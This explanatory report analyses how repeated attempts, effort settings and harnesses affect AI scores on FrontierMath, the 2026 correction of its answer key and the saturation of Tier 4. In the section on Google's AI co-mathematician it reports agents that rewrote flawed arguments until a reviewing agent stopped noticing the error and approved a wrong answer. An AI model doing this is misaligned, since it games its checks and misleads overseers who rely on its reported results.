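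Burnham found that gains shrank with each doubling of attempts, which is a stronger result than shrinking gains per attempt. *MATH-Beyond* (2025) found, averaging over 21 models, that each additional block of 64 attempts solved fewer new problems than the one before. Logarithmic growth would also produce that pattern, because the 64 attempts between 64 and 128 would add as much as the 512 attempts between 512 and 1,024.

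Repeated attempts helped more in a recent test outside mathematics. *Blind Spots* (2026) gave models 32 attempts at each of a set of command-line tasks. The strongest model in the comparison, GLM-5.2, rose from 72.8% with one attempt to 92.0% with 32, and the small model Tmax-9B rose from 55.1% to 84.0%. Repetition removed 71% and 64% of their first-attempt failures, compared with 24% of GPT-5's on FrontierMath. The models and tasks differ in too many ways for this comparison to isolate the effect of research mathematics. Still, GPT-5 eliminated a smaller share of its failures despite having more room to improve, which suggests that most of them were not due to bad luck.

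### Problems that any model had solved

The 32 GPT-5 runs used one model in one harness, so Burnham also counted the problems solved in at least one of the 127 runs that Epoch AI had on record. The total was 165 of 290 problems, or 57%.

| Group of runs | Runs | Solved at least once | Problems solved in no other group |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Agent | 16 | 49% | 14 |
| GPT-5, medium effort | 32 | 46% | 1 |
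| Various models on Epoch AI's standard test | 52 | 37% | 7 |
| o4-mini | 20 | 33% | 1 |
| Small experiments with three models | 6 | 33% | 0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Deep Think | 1 | 29% | 2 |

The groups' solved problems overlap heavily. Of the 165 problems, 140 were solved by at least two groups, and GPT-5's 32 runs added only one that no other group had solved. The published totals imply that GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent solved 124 of the same problems, compared with about 66 expected if their successes were unrelated. Burnham concluded that models from different developers have rather similar skills, so switching to another model added less than one might hope. ChatGPT Agent was the main exception. It solved 14 problems that no other group solved, which Burnham attributed to web search. Models can't simply look up the answers to FrontierMath problems, but some problems require them to adapt an obscure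 result.

Models had solved a larger share of the problems in the lower tiers. Tier 1 has only about 58 of the 290 problems, so even if models had solved all of them, at least roughly 107 of the 165 solved problems must have come from Tiers 2 and 3. The count doesn't show whether scores on the harder tiers level off sooner with more runs, because it gives only one total for each tier.

Burnham then estimated how far the 57% total could rise if someone kept rerunning the same models. He assumed ChatGPT Agent's gains would keep shrinking, from 4.0 points to about 3, 2 and then 1, which would add six points. He expected at most one more point from GPT-5. If the two models solved entirely different new problems, the total would reach 64%. He had no good curve for the other models, so he assumed they would together add six more points, again without overlap, bringing the total to 70%. At the time,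 he estimated that no more than 10% of the benchmark's problems were faulty, which left about 20% that were probably beyond the models of October 2025.

Assuming no overlap raises the estimate, but the assumption about the shape of ChatGPT Agent's curve may lower it by more. If each further doubling of attempts reduced the number of unsolved problems by 7.5%, as the last two did, ChatGPT Agent alone would reach about 68% after 1,024 attempts, rather than stopping at 55% as in Burnham's method. The curve's five points are too few to show which is right, so the 70% cap is less certain than the one for GPT-5.

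### Whether the unsolved problems were out of reach

To check the ceiling, Burnham drew ten problems at random from those that no run of any model had solved and gave GPT-5 another 100 attempts at each. None of the 1,000 attempts succeeded. It was sensible to spend the extra attempts on unsolved problems because, as *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (2025) points out, pass@k at large k depends almost entirely on the hardest problems, and it hardly matters whether a model's chance of solving an easier one on a single attempt is 0.25 or 0.75.

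But a thousand failures are only weak evidence that p is 0. If p were 1 in 1,000 for all ten problems, the chance of 1,000 straight failures would be 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or 37%. Raising p from 0 to 1 in 1,000 for the 53 hopeless problems in the invented set barely changes the early curve, which becomes 29, 34, 39, 43, 46 and 48%. But the score would be about 80% after 1,000 attempts and nearly 100% after 10,000, so a curve that looks almost flat at 32 attempts may still have more than half of its rise ahead.

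Burnham acknowledged that the experiment couldn't distinguish a zero chance of solving a problem from a small one. He gave the example of a problem whose solution has ten steps, each of which the model gets right half the time. The model would solve it once in 1,024 attempts on average and need about 709 attempts for an even chance of success, but he would still call it within reach. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) makes the point more generally. As attempts increase, the failure rate approaches the share of problems the model has exactly zero chance of solving, and that limit can't be determined from the share still unsolved after 32 attempts.

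*Beyond Repeated Sampling* (2026) collected problems that a model had answered incorrectly in all 128 attempts, then sampled 128 new answers to each. This time, the model solved about 19% of the problems at least once. If the same were true of FrontierMath's unsolved problems, a random sample of ten would still yield no solutions about 12% of the time.

The choice of problems also limits what the check shows about GPT-5. GPT-5 had left 156 problems unsolved in its 32 runs, but other models had solved 31 of those, and Burnham drew only from the remaining 125. The 31 excluded problems are the ones GPT-5 was most likely to have a small but real chance of solving, and solving them all would have raised its score from 46% to 57%. Ten problems is also a small sample of the 125. If GPT-5 would have solved 15 of the 125 within 100 more attempts, a draw of ten would have missed all 15 about a quarter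 of the time. Burnham claimed only that the result ruled out there being many more problems that GPT-5 could solve with 100 more tries, and the result does make that unlikely.

The original 32 runs give firmer evidence about how GPT-5 would have scored with 64 attempts. Testers normally calculate pass@16 from 32 runs by averaging over every choice of 16, as Brown and colleagues did for their curves. A problem that the model solved in exactly one run appears in half of those choices, so it counts as half a problem at N = 16 and a whole one at N = 32. Epoch AI appears to have averaged in this way, since its gains are not whole numbers of problems. The last doubling gained about 4.4 problems, so GPT-5 can have solved at most nine problems exactly once. The order of the runs is arbitrary, so on average the final run added at most 9/32 of a new problem. At that rate, another 32 runs would add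 at most nine problems, or three points. GPT-5 would therefore probably have stayed below 50% at 64 attempts, though it might have passed 50% at 10,000.

GPT-5.4 Pro, a later model, solved more of the problems in Tiers 1 to 3 than GPT-5 had in 32 attempts. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that it solved 52% of the problems whose solutions OpenAI held and 42% of the others, or about 50% overall. Models had already solved 57% of the problems at least once, so the improvement could in principle come entirely from greater reliability on those problems. Burnham had proposed watching whether gains came from reliability or from solving new problems, because he regarded only the latter as a meaningful advance in capability. The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems* later reported 87% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5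 at maximum effort, but that score was on the corrected problems, so subtracting the old 57% doesn't show how many new ones it solved.

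## The 2026 correction of FrontierMath's answers

When Burnham estimated that the models of October 2025 could not solve about 20% of FrontierMath, he allowed for errors in 10% of the problems. This looked generous at the time, because Epoch AI had reviewed a random sample a second time and found that roughly 1 problem in 20 needed correcting, about the same as in ImageNet, a widely used set of labelled photographs. Epoch AI had estimated an error rate of 7% when FrontierMath came out, and by October 2025 it knew of uncorrected errors in only 2% of the problems.

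On 12 June 2026, Epoch AI released a corrected version of FrontierMath (v2), which addressed errors in 42% of the problems, a much higher share than previously estimated.

| | Problems in v1 | Corrected | Removed | Share with errors | Problems in v2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiers 1 to 3 | 300 | 123 | 5 | 43% | 295 |
| Tier 4 | 50 | 12 | 7 | 38% | 43 |
| Total | 350 | 135 | 12 | 42% | 338 |

### How the audit worked

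On 11 May 2026 Epoch AI announced that an initial AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. Epoch believed most of the flags were valid but withheld new scores until people had reviewed the problems thoroughly. The final share of faulty problems is larger than a third, so either the human review added more faults than it dismissed or the final count includes less serious ones.

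Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) describes the errors as small but critical. The blogger abvx, in *FrontierMath Was Supposed to Be the Wall*, lists lost signs, off-by-one counts, and correct solutions copied wrongly into the checking code, and says GPT-5.5 reportedly found many of the errors. The post cites no source for these claims, though its list fits Epoch AI's description.

Three repairs that Epoch AI made in January 2026, before the audit, are better documented. In one Tier 4 problem the grader was at fault, so Epoch AI regraded the old answers and credited GPT-5 Pro and four configurations of GPT-5.2 with a correct solution. In another, the problem statement was wrong, so the old answers were to a different question. Epoch AI gave the corrected problem to every model that had scored above 10% on Tier 4, and only GPT-5.2 Pro and GPT-5.2 at high effort solved it. The third repair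 corrected the statement of a public problem. Several models had correctly answered the question as written, but its author had intended a different one. Tier 4 has 48 private problems, so one such repair there moves a model's score by two percentage points.

The reason the earlier reviews missed so much is less clear. According to an article on the reference site Systems Analysis, a second review of 35 problems in the original FrontierMath paper found two wrong answers, six cases of missing assumptions and two problems that were too easy to guess. Two out of 35 is close to the early estimate of 1 in 20. Adding the missing assumptions brings the share to as much as 23%, so part of the later surprise may come from what Epoch AI chose to count as an error. But if 42% of the problems in the benchmark at that time were faulty, a perfect reviewer would have found about 15 in a sample of 35, and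 would have found eight or fewer only about 2% of the time. Either the reviewers overlooked some faults or the problems Epoch AI added later were worse.

Reviewers could easily miss such errors. A Tier 3 problem can take a specialist days to solve from scratch, so a reviewer will be tempted to follow the author's solution instead, and it is easy to read past a wrong sign in someone else's argument. *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (Wang, Bianchi and colleagues, 2026) argues that expert-written tasks in general often contain unstated assumptions and fragile grading code that human checkers can't reliably catch. It proposes an AI system that audits each task individually. Epoch AI has since begun to audit other benchmarks in a project called Benchmark Reviews, which Stewart (2026) announced in *The Epoch Brief* in October.

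### Scores before and after

Epoch AI reported that all models scored higher on v2 and stayed in roughly the same order. One would expect this if a wrong stored answer usually lowers every capable model's score by the same amount.

GPT-5.5 is the clearest case of a large rise. At xhigh effort it reportedly scored 35% on the old Tier 4, and abvx gives its score on the corrected Tier 4 as about 72.5%. The correction alone could explain nearly all of this rise, but only if almost every change to the problems raised the model's score. A score of 35% is 17 of the 48 private problems, and Epoch AI removed seven, which leaves 41. If none of the 17 solved problems was faulty, and GPT-5.5 went from failing all 12 corrected problems to solving all of them, it would have solved 29 of 41, or 71%.

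That would be odd if the corrected problems were typical, because on the same assumptions GPT-5.5 had solved only 17 of the 29 problems that needed no repair. At that rate it would have solved about seven of the 12 corrected problems and scored 59% overall. The audit may help explain the higher score. An AI model can most easily show that an answer is wrong when it can work out the right one, so an AI-assisted audit will tend to find faults in problems that models can solve. Chance probably contributed too, since two extra correct answers add five points, and the two tests may have differed in other ways.

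For Tiers 1 to 3, the comparison has to use different models. On v1, Epoch AI measured 50% for GPT-5.4 Pro, and Tech Jack Solutions, a technology site, lists 52% for GPT-5.5 Pro, which it labels self-reported. On v2, Claude Fable 5 scored 87%. Much of this difference could also come from the correction. If all 128 faulty problems were among the 290 private ones, only 162 private problems were sound. A model that solved 87% of those and got no credit for the rest would have scored 49% on v1, slightly less than GPT-5.4 Pro.

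The rise on Tier 4 also weakens the old worry that OpenAI's models had memorised FrontierMath's answers. OpenAI held the solutions to 28 of the 48 private Tier 4 problems. A model that had memorised those solutions would have earned points for wrong answers on v1 and lost them when Epoch AI corrected the answers. GPT-5.5's score roughly doubled instead, which is evidence against large-scale memorisation.

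### How wrong answers flatten a curve

Let e be the share of problems on which the grader rejects every correct answer, and let f(N) be a model's pass@N on the remaining problems. If the model never happens to give one of the wrong stored answers, then

measured pass@N = (1 − e) · f(N)

Since f(N) can't exceed 1, the measured score levels off at 1 − e or lower, however capable the model is and however many attempts it gets. With errors of this kind in 42% of problems, the limit is 58%. The problems with wrong answers can't be identified from the curve alone, because every attempt is marked wrong both on those problems and on problems the model can't solve.

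Errors of this kind multiply both the plateau's height and the gain from each doubling of the budget by 1 − e. If e is 0.4, a doubling that really adds 1.5 points adds only 0.9 to the measured score. Someone who stops raising the budget when a doubling adds less than one point will therefore stop too early and think that the plateau has begun.

Burnham's 32 runs of GPT-5 show how much this could matter. The table is based on the extreme case, where 128 of the 290 problems were faulty and GPT-5 got no credit for any of them. The last column shows what share of the remaining unsolved sound problems GPT-5 solved each time the number of attempts doubled.

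| Attempts | Problems solved | Share of all 290 | Share of 162 sound problems | Removed by doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85 | 29% | 52% | |
| 2 | 101 | 35% | 62% | 21% |
| 4 | 114 | 39% | 70% | 21% |
| 8 | 123 | 43% | 76% | 19% |
| 16 | 130 | 45% | 80% | 18% |
| 32 | 134 | 46% | 83% | 13% |

Burnham's finding that gains shrink still holds, because multiplying every score by the same constant doesn't change it. But the correction considerably changes how to interpret it. If scores level off around 46%, something seems to be preventing further progress, whereas at 83% gains shrink because few unsolved problems remain, as must happen on any benchmark as scores near 100%.

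On the original figures, the share of unsolved problems that each doubling removed fell from 8% to 2.5%. In the extreme case, that share stays near 20% for four doublings and drops only at the last, so most of the curve is close to a power law with no obvious ceiling. Repeated attempts would also have solved 64% of the problems GPT-5 failed on its first attempt, rather than 24%. That is about the same share as for the small model on command-line tasks, so the apparent contrast between research mathematics and other work would be largely due to errors in the answer key.

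### Faulty problems that models "solved"

The extreme case is almost certainly too extreme, because models probably got credit for some faulty problems. A model can make the same mistake as the problem's author, for instance by overlooking the same special case. A problem statement may omit an assumption that any sensible reader would supply, so the stored answer is right for the problem as readers understand it. Some answers may also have been easy to guess.

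The number of problems solved by at least one model also suggests that some faulty problems earned credit. By October 2025 models had solved 165 of the 290 private problems at least once. If faulty problems never earned credit, only 162 of these could have been solved, or at most 172 if all ten public problems were faulty. The 2025 models would therefore have had to solve almost every sound problem, yet the much stronger Claude Fable 5 still failed on 13% of the corrected problems. If the 2025 models had together solved, say, 90% of 162 sound problems, or 146, the other 19 successes would have been on faulty ones.

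This also means that scores on some individual problems should have fallen in v2, because a shared mistake no longer earned a point. Overall scores still rose because models gained more points from the correction than they lost.

### The 2025 ceilings after the correction

Burnham estimated that 20% of FrontierMath was too hard for the models of 2025 by subtracting 70% for problems within reach and 10% for errors. With the later error count of 128 out of 290, or 44%, the same subtraction gives minus 14%. So the 70% was too high, or it included many faulty problems, or both, and the subtraction no longer gives a usable estimate.

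The share of the old ceiling that came from errors is unknown, because Epoch AI counts corrected and removed problems by tier and not by whether a model had solved them. No model had solved 125 of the problems in any run, and nearly the same number of problems in the set were faulty, but the totals are compatible with any overlap from none to all 125. If errors had been equally common among solved and unsolved problems, about 55 of the 125 would have been faulty. The real number is probably higher, since a problem is less likely to be counted as solved when its listed answer is wrong.

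Burnham's extra test of ten unsolved problems has the same weakness. At the rate of 55 in 125, four or five of the ten would have been faulty, and GPT-5 could have failed those no matter how many attempts it made. This further weakens the evidence from its thousand failures.

For GPT-5 alone, the forecast of a score below 50% after 64 attempts still holds for v1, but it can't be used to measure what GPT-5 could do in mathematics.

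Errors also distort comparisons between research problems and olympiad problems. Juries and hundreds of contestants work through every IMO problem, so a wrong official answer would not last long. A FrontierMath problem had an author and perhaps one or two reviewers. Suppose a model, given enough attempts, solves 90% of the sound problems in both kinds of set. If errors cause correct solutions to be marked wrong on 1% of the olympiad problems and 40% of the research problems, its scores will level off at about 89% and 54%. The 2025 results therefore can't show that scores level off lower on research problems unless the comparison allows for errors.

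The corrected set may still contain errors. If an AI-assisted audit mostly finds errors in problems that models can solve, the remaining errors will be concentrated in the problems that models fail, where they do the most to make scores appear to plateau. The effect can only be small in Tier 4, where GPT-6 Astra at medium effort scored 97.6%, or 40 of the 41 private problems, according to LLM Reference, which cites Epoch AI's data. It could be larger in Tiers 1 to 3, where OpenAI reported 89% for GPT-5.6 Sol in July 2026, according to Systems Analysis. Wrong answers could account for some or all of the remaining 11%.

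## FrontierMath Tier 4, from about 5% to saturation

Epoch AI launched Tier 4 on 11 July 2025. The best score at the time was about 5%, according to *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！* (2026), an article by the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI (量子位). Manifold's forecasting question *What will be the best performance on FrontierMath Tier 4* gives a more exact figure of 6.25% for o4-mini at high effort, or three of the 48 private problems. No model had solved a fourth problem in any run. According to QbitAI, even those three solutions relied on correct assumptions that the models had not fully justified.

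Fourteen months later, GPT-6 Astra solved 40 of the 41 private problems in the corrected set. Both models and reasoning budgets had changed, and developers often released a better model together with a more expensive way to run it. The scores by date therefore don't show which change caused the improvement.

| Date | Best single run | Problems solved by any model so far |
|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | 3 of 48 (o4-mini, high effort) | 3 |
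| October 2025 | 6 of 48 (GPT-5 Pro) | 9 |
| March 2026 | 18 of 48 (GPT-5.4 Pro) | 20 |
| May 2026 | 23 of 48 (AI co-mathematician) | 25 |
| September 2026, corrected set | 40 of 41 (GPT-6 Astra) | 41 |

In October 2025, the best single run solved two thirds of the problems that any model had solved in any run. From March 2026 onwards, the best single run solved at least nine tenths of them.

### Sampling error on a small set

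If a model solves a share p of problems like those in Tier 4, the standard error of its score on n problems is

√(p(1 − p)/n)

The standard error is about 5 points for a score of 13% on 48 problems and 7 points for 38%. Near 100%, the formula gives smaller values (2.4 points for 40 out of 41) but is less reliable.

When two models are compared on the same 48 problems, run-to-run variation in each model's score matters more. GPT-5 Pro's two runs in October 2025 disagreed on four problems, which gives a rough estimate of that variation. If a model solves a problem with probability p, two runs disagree on it with probability 2p(1 − p), and the problem adds p(1 − p) to the variance of a single run's total. Four disagreements therefore suggest a variance of about 2 and a standard deviation of about 1.4 problems, or 3 percentage points. The difference between two such runs would have a standard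 deviation of about 2 problems. The estimate is crude, because it rests on four disagreements and only one of the runs had web search, but it is enough to show that a gap of one or two problems is weak evidence that one model is better.

### The costly modes of 2025

Google commissioned *Evaluating Gemini 2.5 Deep Think's math capabilities* from Epoch AI, which kept editorial control. The testers ran the evaluation manually in the Gemini app and allowed one turn of conversation per problem. Deep Think set records of 29% on Tiers 1 to 3 and 10% on Tier 4, where it solved five problems.

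Deep Think scored 19 points higher on Tiers 1 to 3 than the regular Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had scored 10%. Some of that gap comes from how the two were tested. According to Epoch AI, Gemini 2.5 Pro lost 21 of the 290 problems to connection errors, each of which counted as a wrong answer. Deep Think could also search the web from inside the app. Google described the public version of Deep Think as a variation of the model that reached gold-medal level at the IMO, so it may have differed from Gemini 2.5 Pro in training as well as in the amount of computation it used.

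GPT-5 Pro then beat Deep Think on Tier 4 by one problem, a difference that Epoch AI rightly called insignificant. Grok 4 Heavy scored lower than both. Earlier models had solved eight Tier 4 problems between them, and the three costly products together solved those eight and only one new one. GPT-5 Pro solved the new problem in both of its runs and seven of the older eight in at least one run. In a few runs, the costly products therefore mostly solved problems that cheaper models had already solved between them.

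Their lead over ordinary models didn't last either. Aigazine, a news site, later listed GPT-5 at high effort with 12.5%, or six problems, the same as GPT-5 Pro. That score probably dates from after Epoch AI raised its token cap tenfold in November 2025. Gemini 3 Pro, also an ordinary model, solved nine of the 48 problems (19%) and lost three to connection errors, so it might have reached 25% if it had solved those too. Grok 4 had the most such failures, solving one problem in July 2025 and losing eight to timeouts and network errors.

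### GPT-5.2 at four settings

A single model tested at several settings gives cleaner evidence. Aigazine reported these Tier 4 scores for GPT-5.2: 14.6% (7 problems) at medium effort, 14.6% (7) at high, 16.7% (8) at xhigh and 29.2% (14) for GPT-5.2 Pro. The scores appear to predate Epoch AI's January 2026 repairs, which changed each score by about one problem and left the pattern largely the same.

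Raising GPT-5.2's effort setting by two steps solved only one extra problem, which is well within the variation between runs. The more expensive Pro mode then solved six more, so testing only the three effort settings would have suggested a plateau too early. Either Pro used far more computing than xhigh, or it used computing differently, for instance by comparing several lines of thought before it answered. OpenAI has not published enough about Pro to tell which.

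GPT-5.2 Pro scored 31%, against a previous record of 19%, according to a later Aigazine report. The standard errors of the two scores are about 7 and 6 points, so the 12-point difference has a standard error of nearly 9. The error bars therefore don't quite prove that the gap is real, although the report treats them as proof. The gap between Pro and xhigh is better evidence, because it concerns one model family on the same 48 problems. That gap is six problems, three times the rough standard deviation of 2 estimated above. The Pro scores may vary more than that, since the model solved more problems, but luck is unlikely to explain the whole gap.

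### One run of GPT-5.4 Pro and ten runs of GPT-5.4

In March 2026 GPT-5.4 Pro scored 38% on Tier 4 in a single run, solving 18 of the 48 problems. Epoch AI then ran the ordinary GPT-5.4 ten times at xhigh effort. The model solved 18 problems at least once, so its pass@10 score was also 38%.

Equal totals can come from different sets of problems, as GPT-5 Pro's two runs showed. In its ten xhigh runs, GPT-5.4 solved a problem by the mathematician Bartosz Naskręcki that no model had solved before, so GPT-5.4 Pro had not solved it. The two models' sets of 18 therefore cover at least 19 different problems. They cover at most 20, because that was the total solved by all models in all runs, so the sets share 16 or 17 problems.

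GPT-5.4 Pro therefore looks very much like a replacement for repeated attempts with GPT-5.4. It is more useful than the equal scores suggest, because it returns a single answer, while ten runs of GPT-5.4 can give the user ten different answers to choose from.

The match also limits the explanations of how Pro works. If Pro only made ten xhigh attempts and picked one, it would have to recognise the right answer almost perfectly to match pass@10. It seems more likely that Pro makes more than ten attempts, or that each line of thought is longer or builds on the others. Epoch AI's announcement doesn't include token counts or costs, so it's unclear whether one Pro run cost less than ten ordinary ones. It also omits the average single-run score at xhigh, so it's unclear how much GPT-5.4 gained from the nine extra runs.

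GPT-5.4 Pro solved another problem that no model had solved before. Apart from the two new problems, models had solved 18 before March 2026, and GPT-5.4 Pro solved 17 of those in one run. Its record score therefore came almost entirely from more reliably solving problems that some earlier model had solved at least once. Memorised answers don't seem to have helped it. It solved 7 of the 28 problems that OpenAI had seen and 11 of the 20 that it had not, though Epoch AI found that this difference was not statistically significant.

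### The overlooked preprint

GPT-5.4 Pro may have solved the new problem by using a published result in place of a long stretch of reasoning. In Epoch AI's preliminary analysis, the model seemed to have found a 2011 preprint, unknown to the problem's author, that let it skip much of the intended work. It is unclear whether the model searched for the preprint or remembered it from training.

The rules allow looking up papers, which Epoch AI considers legitimate because the problems themselves are not public. But this complicates the claim that a problem would take an expert weeks, because that estimate assumes the expert starts from the same literature as the problem's author.

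A problem related to one of the public samples describes a function that specialists know as the stack-sorting map and asks for a quantity whose formula appeared in a 2020 paper by Defant. A solver can recall the formula, derive it, or calculate the quantity in small cases and extrapolate. Epoch AI found that Deep Think sometimes recalled the formula correctly but credited it to the wrong paper. When it tried to work the formula out from scratch, it succeeded only by extrapolating from small cases. Recalling the formula takes very few tokens, while deriving it could take more than any budget allows. Epoch AI designs the actual FrontierMath problems so that the answers are hard to guess from small cases.

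The problem authors' ratings are consistent with this. For Tiers 1 to 3, authors rated each problem from 1 to 5 for how much background knowledge, precise execution and creativity it needed. Deep Think did worse on problems rated high for background (a correlation of −0.22) and precision (−0.24), but its results hardly varied with the creativity rating (−0.09). All three correlations are weak. Epoch AI's explanation is that knowledge can partly substitute for creativity, since someone who knows more of the earlier work has less to reinvent.

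If that is right, the benefit of a larger budget depends partly on what a model can look up. Extra tokens are of little use to a model trying to rederive a theorem, but they help a lot if it can keep searching until it finds the theorem. An expensive product with a search tool may then get credit for better reasoning when the improvement came from search. The one available check doesn't show a large effect, though. GPT-5 Pro solved six problems in the web app, where it could search, and six in Epoch AI's standard test, where it could not.

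### Google's AI co-mathematician

The largest gain from extra spending on Tier 4 came from a harness. *AI co-mathematician* (Zheng, von Glehn et al., 2026) describes a Google DeepMind system in which many AI agents work on a mathematical project for hours. A coordinating agent divides the project into parallel workstreams, each led by an agent that can search the literature, write and run code on separate cloud machines, or ask another agent for a proof. Reviewing agents then look for errors and send flawed work back.

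On the original Tier 4, the co-mathematician solved 23 of 48 problems, or 48%. Its base model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, had scored 19%, or nine problems. Epoch AI's staff entered the problems and collected the answers, and the developers saw neither the problems nor the work in progress. In a single run, the co-mathematician solved 20 of the 22 problems that other systems had already solved, and three that no system had solved before.

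Zheng and colleagues attribute the gain over Gemini 3.1 Pro to the parallel investigations, the enforced reviews and their tools. The system had no limit on tokens or model calls, and they say it probably cost more to run than the systems Epoch AI had tested before. The 14 extra problems therefore reflect both a better-organised process and a much larger budget. Some of the agents also used Gemini Deep Think, which is itself expensive, and the system could search the literature. The paper doesn't include repeated runs of Gemini 3.1 Pro on Tier 4, which would have shown how many of the 14 the model could solve with more attempts.

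The system could also waste its reasoning budget. Sometimes an agent that couldn't repair an argument kept rewriting it until the reviewer no longer noticed the error and approved a wrong answer, which is arguably worse than no answer. In other cases, which the developers call a "death spiral," the agents never agreed and kept revising and rejecting the argument while the reasoning became steadily more fanciful.

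### Saturation on the corrected problems

The scores rose further on the June 2026 version, partly because Epoch AI had repaired or removed faulty problems. GPT-5 Pro, an older model, had solved six of the 48 original problems (13%), for example, or seven (15%) after a regrading. When Epoch AI ran it again on the corrected set, it solved eight of 41 (19.5%).

The newer models scored far higher. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports 83% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 97.6% for GPT-6 Astra. It also reports 87.8% for Claude Fable 5, while QbitAI reports 90.2%, a difference of one problem. The next table shows selected later results from Epoch AI's data, as LLM Reference lists them up to October 2026. The list includes only each model's best-scoring setting.

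| Model | Effort | Score | Start of run |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | max | 100% | 29 September |
| GPT-6 Astra | medium | 97.6% | 30 August |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | max | 95.0% | 22 September |
| GPT-6 Sol | max | 90.0% | 22 September |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | max | 87.8% | 1 September |
| Gemini 4 Argon | high | 78.0% | 13 October |
| GPT-6 Luna | max | 56.1% | 22 September |
| Qwen3.8 Max | xhigh | 46.3% | 4 August |
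| Kimi K3 | max | 39.0% | 17 July |
| Mistral Large 4 | high | 26.8% | 12 October |
| GPT-5 Pro | high | 19.5% | 12 June |
| Grok 4.7 | xhigh | 17.1% | 22 September |

(Scores of 95.0% and 90.0% fit 38 and 36 correct answers out of 40, so one problem probably went unscored in each of those runs.)

In September 2026 Astra solved the one problem that no model had solved before, and Epoch AI declared the tier saturated. Epoch AI was counting successes by all models in all runs, so this is consistent with Astra's score of 40 out of 41 (97.6%). QbitAI presumes that Astra missed some other problem in the run behind that score. Jay Pantone of Marquette University, who wrote the last problem to be solved, said that earlier models had always looked for a numerical shortcut, while Astra's solution was quite close to his own. So Astra solved at least this problem without relying on a lucky search or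 a guessed pattern. Later that month, GPT-6.1 Sol solved every problem in one run.

Only the best models have saturated the tier. GPT-6 Luna at maximum effort solved 17 fewer problems than Astra at medium, although both belong to the same generation of OpenAI models. Grok 4.7 at xhigh effort solved fewer than GPT-5 Pro, a model almost a year older. In these comparisons, a high effort setting did not make up for a weaker model within Epoch AI's limit of a million tokens per problem.

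### One model at several budgets

The next table lists the Tier 4 comparisons that keep the model fixed. The 17 for GPT-5.5 at xhigh corresponds to the reported 35% on the original problems, and the figure for GPT-5.5 Pro comes from a listing that doesn't name the evaluator. None of these scores comes with a token count or a cost, so it isn't possible to calculate how many points each doubling of either one adds.

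| Model | Cheaper use | Costlier use | Extra problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | high effort: 6 of 48 | Pro: 6 of 48 | 0 |
| GPT-5 Pro | one run: 6 of 48 | either of two runs: 8 of 48 | 2 |
| GPT-5.2 | medium effort: 7 of 48 | high effort: 7 of 48 | 0 |
| GPT-5.2 | high effort: 7 of 48 | xhigh effort: 8 of 48 | 1 |
| GPT-5.2 | xhigh effort: 8 of 48 | Pro: 14 of 48 | 6 |
| GPT-5.5 | xhigh effort: 17 of 48 | Pro: 19 of 48 | 2 |
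| Gemini 3.1 Pro | standard test: 9 of 48 | AI co-mathematician: 23 of 48 | 14 |
| GPT-6 Astra | medium effort: 40 of 41 | best at any effort: 40 of 41 | 0 |

GPT-5.4 is missing because its two results, one run of Pro and ten runs at xhigh, are both costly.

Raising the effort setting never added more than one solved problem in these comparisons. The Pro modes added between zero and six, a spread that could be partly noise with so few problems. The older problem set also limited how much the stronger models could gain. Only about 29 of its 48 private problems needed no repair, so GPT-5.5 at xhigh, which solved 17, had perhaps a dozen sound problems left to solve, and GPT-5.2 at xhigh had about 21.

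The comparison shows little about whether more effort would help Astra, because only one problem was left unsolved. OpenAI's 97.6% is Astra's highest score at any effort setting, and Epoch AI obtained the same score at medium.

### New models or more spending

The clearest evidence that new models drove the rise comes from comparing GPT-5 Pro and GPT-6 Astra, which Epoch AI tested on the same corrected problems. GPT-5 Pro, the expensive version of its generation, solved eight, while Astra solved 40 at a middling effort setting. Astra may have written more than that setting suggests, but its output was capped at a million tokens per problem. At OpenAI's list price of $50 per million output tokens, the most it could cost was about $50 per problem, or about $2,050 for the whole set. If money had been the main obstacle in 2025, spending that much would have overcome it.

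The Pro scores on the original problems support the same conclusion. The total rose from 6 with GPT-5 Pro to 18 with GPT-5.4 Pro, about five months later. OpenAI may have changed how much computing Pro uses, so the difference may not come from the model alone. But the increase is twice the largest gain of any Pro mode over its own base model.

Spending more also raised scores, and the lead it gave lasted roughly three months. GPT-5.2 Pro, the costlier mode, reached 31% by late January 2026, and GPT-5.5 at xhigh effort had passed it with 35% by late April. The co-mathematician's lead seems to have been about as short. If all 23 of its correct answers were to sound problems, it solved around 79% of the sound problems in May, and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 83% on the corrected set in July.

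On these figures, extra spending on a fixed model raised the score by between 0 and about 30 points, and the 30-point gain came from a harness with no spending limit. From GPT-5 Pro to Astra, the score rose 78 points. The gains from spending also didn't add up across releases, because each new model soon did without a costly mode what its predecessor had needed one to do. New models therefore probably account for most of the rise. The rise can't be divided exactly between new models and spending, because training may have improved newer models partly by teaching them to use a long budget well.

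## Google's Deep Think on olympiad proofs and PhD-level exercises

Finding out whether extra computing helps less on research problems than on olympiad problems requires running the same model on both at several budgets. FrontierMath scores alone aren't enough, and few such tests have been published. Feng and colleagues ran one while building Aletheia. They used Gemini Deep Think, which follows several lines of thought in parallel, so they could raise or lower its budget freely.

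Deep Think ran once on each problem at each budget, without tools, and human experts graded its answers. Using a single run prevented anyone from picking the best of several answers, but it also made every point on the curves rather noisy.

### The two problem sets

The olympiad problems came from IMO-ProofBench Advanced, which Luong, Hwang and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning*. Its 30 problems are arranged as five complete IMO papers. IMO medallists wrote 18 of them, six are reworked from the 2024 IMO, and six come from the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad. Every problem requires a proof, which a grader marks from 0 to 7. The suggested marks are 7 for a complete proof, 6 for one with minor errors, 1 for a mostly wrong attempt that contains something relevant, and 0 for anything worse. A model's score is its share of the 210 available points, so each problem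 is worth up to 3.3 percentage points.

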